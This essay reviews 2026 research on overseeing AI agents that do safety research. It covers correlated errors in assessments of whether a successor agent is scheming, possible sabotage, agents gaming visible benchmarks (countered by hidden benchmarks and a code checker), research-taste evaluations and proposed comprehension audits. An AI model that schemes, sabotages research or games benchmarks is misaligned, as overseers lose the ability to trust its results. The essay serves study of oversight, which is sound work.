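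Reading the statement can also be a large task. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem known for its long proof. The theorem's formal statement depends on roughly 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional cases, called the sporadic groups. The author thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that the system had managed to prove it.

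Checking a proof with the kernel resembles checking a policy against a specified objective, while reading the theorem's statement resembles checking the objective itself. Mathematicians could check the statement of the Riemann hypothesis because they already agreed on what it says and could write it in a few lines. Nobody has written a similar definition of a correct vaccine report. The ministry could ask for a proof that a program had averaged four trials correctly, but someone would still have to decide whether averaging them made sense.

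### Pieces that are still matters of judgement

Bowkis and colleagues examine what happens when AI agents take over research that depends on such decisions. In the plan they consider, agents do safety research and help to produce an overall assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next, more capable agent is not *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, developers put the next agent to work, and it helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such an assessment could be badly wrong even if none of the agents sabotages the research.

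Amplification and debate both divide a question into smaller ones, and part of the difficulty is that a smaller question can still require judgement. For example, experts may disagree about how much can be learned about the next agent from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model. The ministry's adviser has the same trouble if the trials took place where malaria spreads all year and her own country has it only in the rainy season. She can look up every number in the trials and still not know how well the results apply to her country.

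Bowkis and colleagues think dividing a question remains useful as long as people judge each piece better than they would judge the whole. They say it is an open question how far this holds for safety research. If the conclusion depends on every piece, people must judge the pieces much better than the whole, because errors accumulate. An adviser who would be right about the whole question 70% of the time would have to be right about each of five independent pieces about 93% of the time to do as well.

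### Five studies with one cause of error

People can also judge every piece correctly but combine the pieces badly. Suppose five studies conclude that a new vaccine will still protect children after ten years, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and a ministry would reasonably stop worrying.

But perhaps all five studies estimate protection with the same blood test. If the studies are wrong exactly when the test is misleading, the chance that all five are wrong is 10%, which is 10,000 times higher. The truth may lie in between. Let c be the probability that the test misleads all five studies at once. Otherwise, each study goes wrong by itself, just often enough to keep its total error rate at 10%. Then

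P(all five wrong) = c + (1 − c) × ((0.1 − c)/(1 − c))⁵

| Chance that the blood test misleads all five, c | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all five studies are wrong | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10% |

When c is 1%, the blood test accounts for only a tenth of each study's errors, but the chance that all five studies are wrong is about 1,000 times what it would be if they were independent. Adding fifty more studies that use the same test would not bring that chance below 1%. Checking the studies one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each study's reported 10% error rate is correct, and the mistake is multiplying those rates as if the studies were independent.

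Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how a model's behaviour arises. They expect AI research to have more of these connections between results than human research, because agents share weights, training data and often a reward model, though human reviewers also share biases. The connections can be hard to find because results can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. If someone tosses two fair coins and records whether they match, knowing one of the three facts doesn't help predict another, but any two determine the third.

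This matters for debate because its best theoretical results concern conclusions that survive a few errors, such as one that 60 of 90 studies support, and a shared cause can make one error count as many. A critic who knew about the blood test could point this out, and the adviser would probably understand. But Bowkis and colleagues object that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine probabilities that depend on one another. Asking an agent to pick a few decisive papers would simplify the calculation, but the conclusion would then depend entirely on the agent's choice.

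Human science has always had this problem, as the long acceptance of the aether shows, and later experiments have usually corrected it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in safety research the correction may come too late, because developers might discover that an assessment was overconfident only after deploying a dangerous system. They also expect AI errors to be harder for reviewers to notice. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it, a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make. However, they do not measure how often AI-written studies are wrong together. The risk depends heavily on that rate, and nobody yet has a good estimate of it.

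### AI researchers with a score to raise

AI agents already do some safety research well on problems with a clear score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner showed this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). They picked ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information, and had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train them out of small open models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, try it for about half an hour on one chip, and get scores on three to five benchmarks.

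For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method with shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 has an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not succeed by improving two benchmarks and ignoring the third. Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark per failure from the agents, and a second AI checked every method's code for cheating.

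The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also improved results on the hidden benchmarks and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When an agent had only one benchmark to improve, its methods did not generalise, which suggests that the variety of scores mattered.

Chen and colleagues then asked 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in technical safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Starting from a human idea did not change how well the agents did.

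The comparison favours the agents in two ways, both of which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents, unlike the human researchers, could revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scores, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of two points, the top one would score about five points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find, rather than as a direct contest.

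That division leaves people with the harder question of what to test. The agents could be scored because researchers had already decided what counts as deception and how to test for it. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly for that reason, and contrast them with tasks such as scalable oversight, where success is hard to measure. Their hidden benchmarks show that the agents did not merely fit the visible ones, but cannot show that the ten failures are the ones that will matter in a much more capable system, or that a model that passes a deception test would be honest when the stakes were higher. People still have to judge whether the tests are the right ones, just as they have to read the statement that a Lean proof establishes.

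### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which appeared in the same month, tested whether AI models can make that kind of judgement, in this case telling which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each researcher first worked alone, then discussed the scores with a partner and revised them.

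Before discussing the proposals, two researchers who compared the same pair preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident. Some disagreements had simple causes, such as one researcher misreading the proposal (17% of cases). Rereading would not resolve the 23% that came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count.

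Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the 92 pairs where a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. To estimate how well people would do on these pairs, they used scores from other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first. Those scores agreed with the first researcher's choice 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

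The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs. The others ranged from about 41% to a little above chance. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite being instructed not to. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, when the two proposals came from different questions.

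Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but both performed near chance here. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither side had made a proper effort, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 could not search the web. More time might well raise both figures. A more serious limitation is that the labels record only what the researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. If the ten researchers shared a mistaken belief about which techniques generalise, they would still agree with one another. A model with better judgement would then score lower, and the test could not distinguish it from a model with poor judgement.

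Two other tests from autumn 2026 suggest that how well a model performs depends heavily on whether the work returns a score. *TasteVal* (2026), from P-Zero Research, gives models a fixed problem and measures how efficiently they design experiments to solve it. On its eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computation that the best human expert used to reach the same result, though the uncertainty is large. The model could see after each experiment whether it was getting closer.

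*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected chance of success. A judge who relied on presentation would therefore miss much of the difference.

Bowkis and colleagues recommend, among other approaches, using later work as a partial answer key. Researchers can give an agent a question that others answered after its training data ended, and see whether it reaches the right conclusion. The ministry could test its report-writing system this way on recent trials. Testing a ten-year forecast would be harder, because a system trained on data up to last year has already read how older vaccines turned out. The ministry would have to use a system whose training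 data ended ten years ago, or wait for the outcome.

### Asking people to explain the work

If nobody can score a result, a developer can at least check whether anyone understands how it was produced. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose this in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026). They worry that AI will produce more work than people can read long before it produces work that people can't understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI already writes at least 75% of their new code, and an OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper says he barely looks at raw code any more.

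In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it, much as in a doctoral oral exam. The group must answer without using AI. At least one member must thoroughly understand the design and what the code does, and the group must be familiar with the main findings and how they follow from the data. If the group fails, work on that research stops, along with any release that depends on it, until they can explain it. A team that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

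The auditors would check only a sample of the work. If nobody understood 20% of a company's projects, ten audits would find at least one of them 89% of the time. If nobody understood 1%, ten audits would find one only about 10% of the time. Sampling can reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but it would probably miss a single important project that nobody understood. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check more carefully when they know they may have to explain themselves.

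Audits would not replace scalable oversight, but laboratories may be using little of it. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented use of such protocols in production, although a laboratory could be using one without saying so. The audits are only a proposal so far, and the paper's evidence is about the problem they are meant to address. It finds that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has grown while reviewers write fewer comments per line.

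An audit tests whether people understand the work, and people can understand an argument that is wrong. A physicist in 1870 could have passed an examination on the aether, which does not exist. The rules also require little explanation of a model's inner workings or the root causes of its behaviour, because nobody in the field can explain these well. That is a fair standard for an examination, but whether a model is scheming may depend on those causes.

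Still, a good examiner might find errors that separate checks would miss, for instance by asking why five studies agree. Before spending any money, the ministry could require its adviser to explain the vaccine report to an outside expert without the AI's help. If she could not explain the statistical appendix, the ministry would learn that it was about to rely on something nobody there understood. If she could explain everything, including the blood test, the ministry would at least know what its decision depended on, though it might still have to wait ten years to find out whether the test was right.
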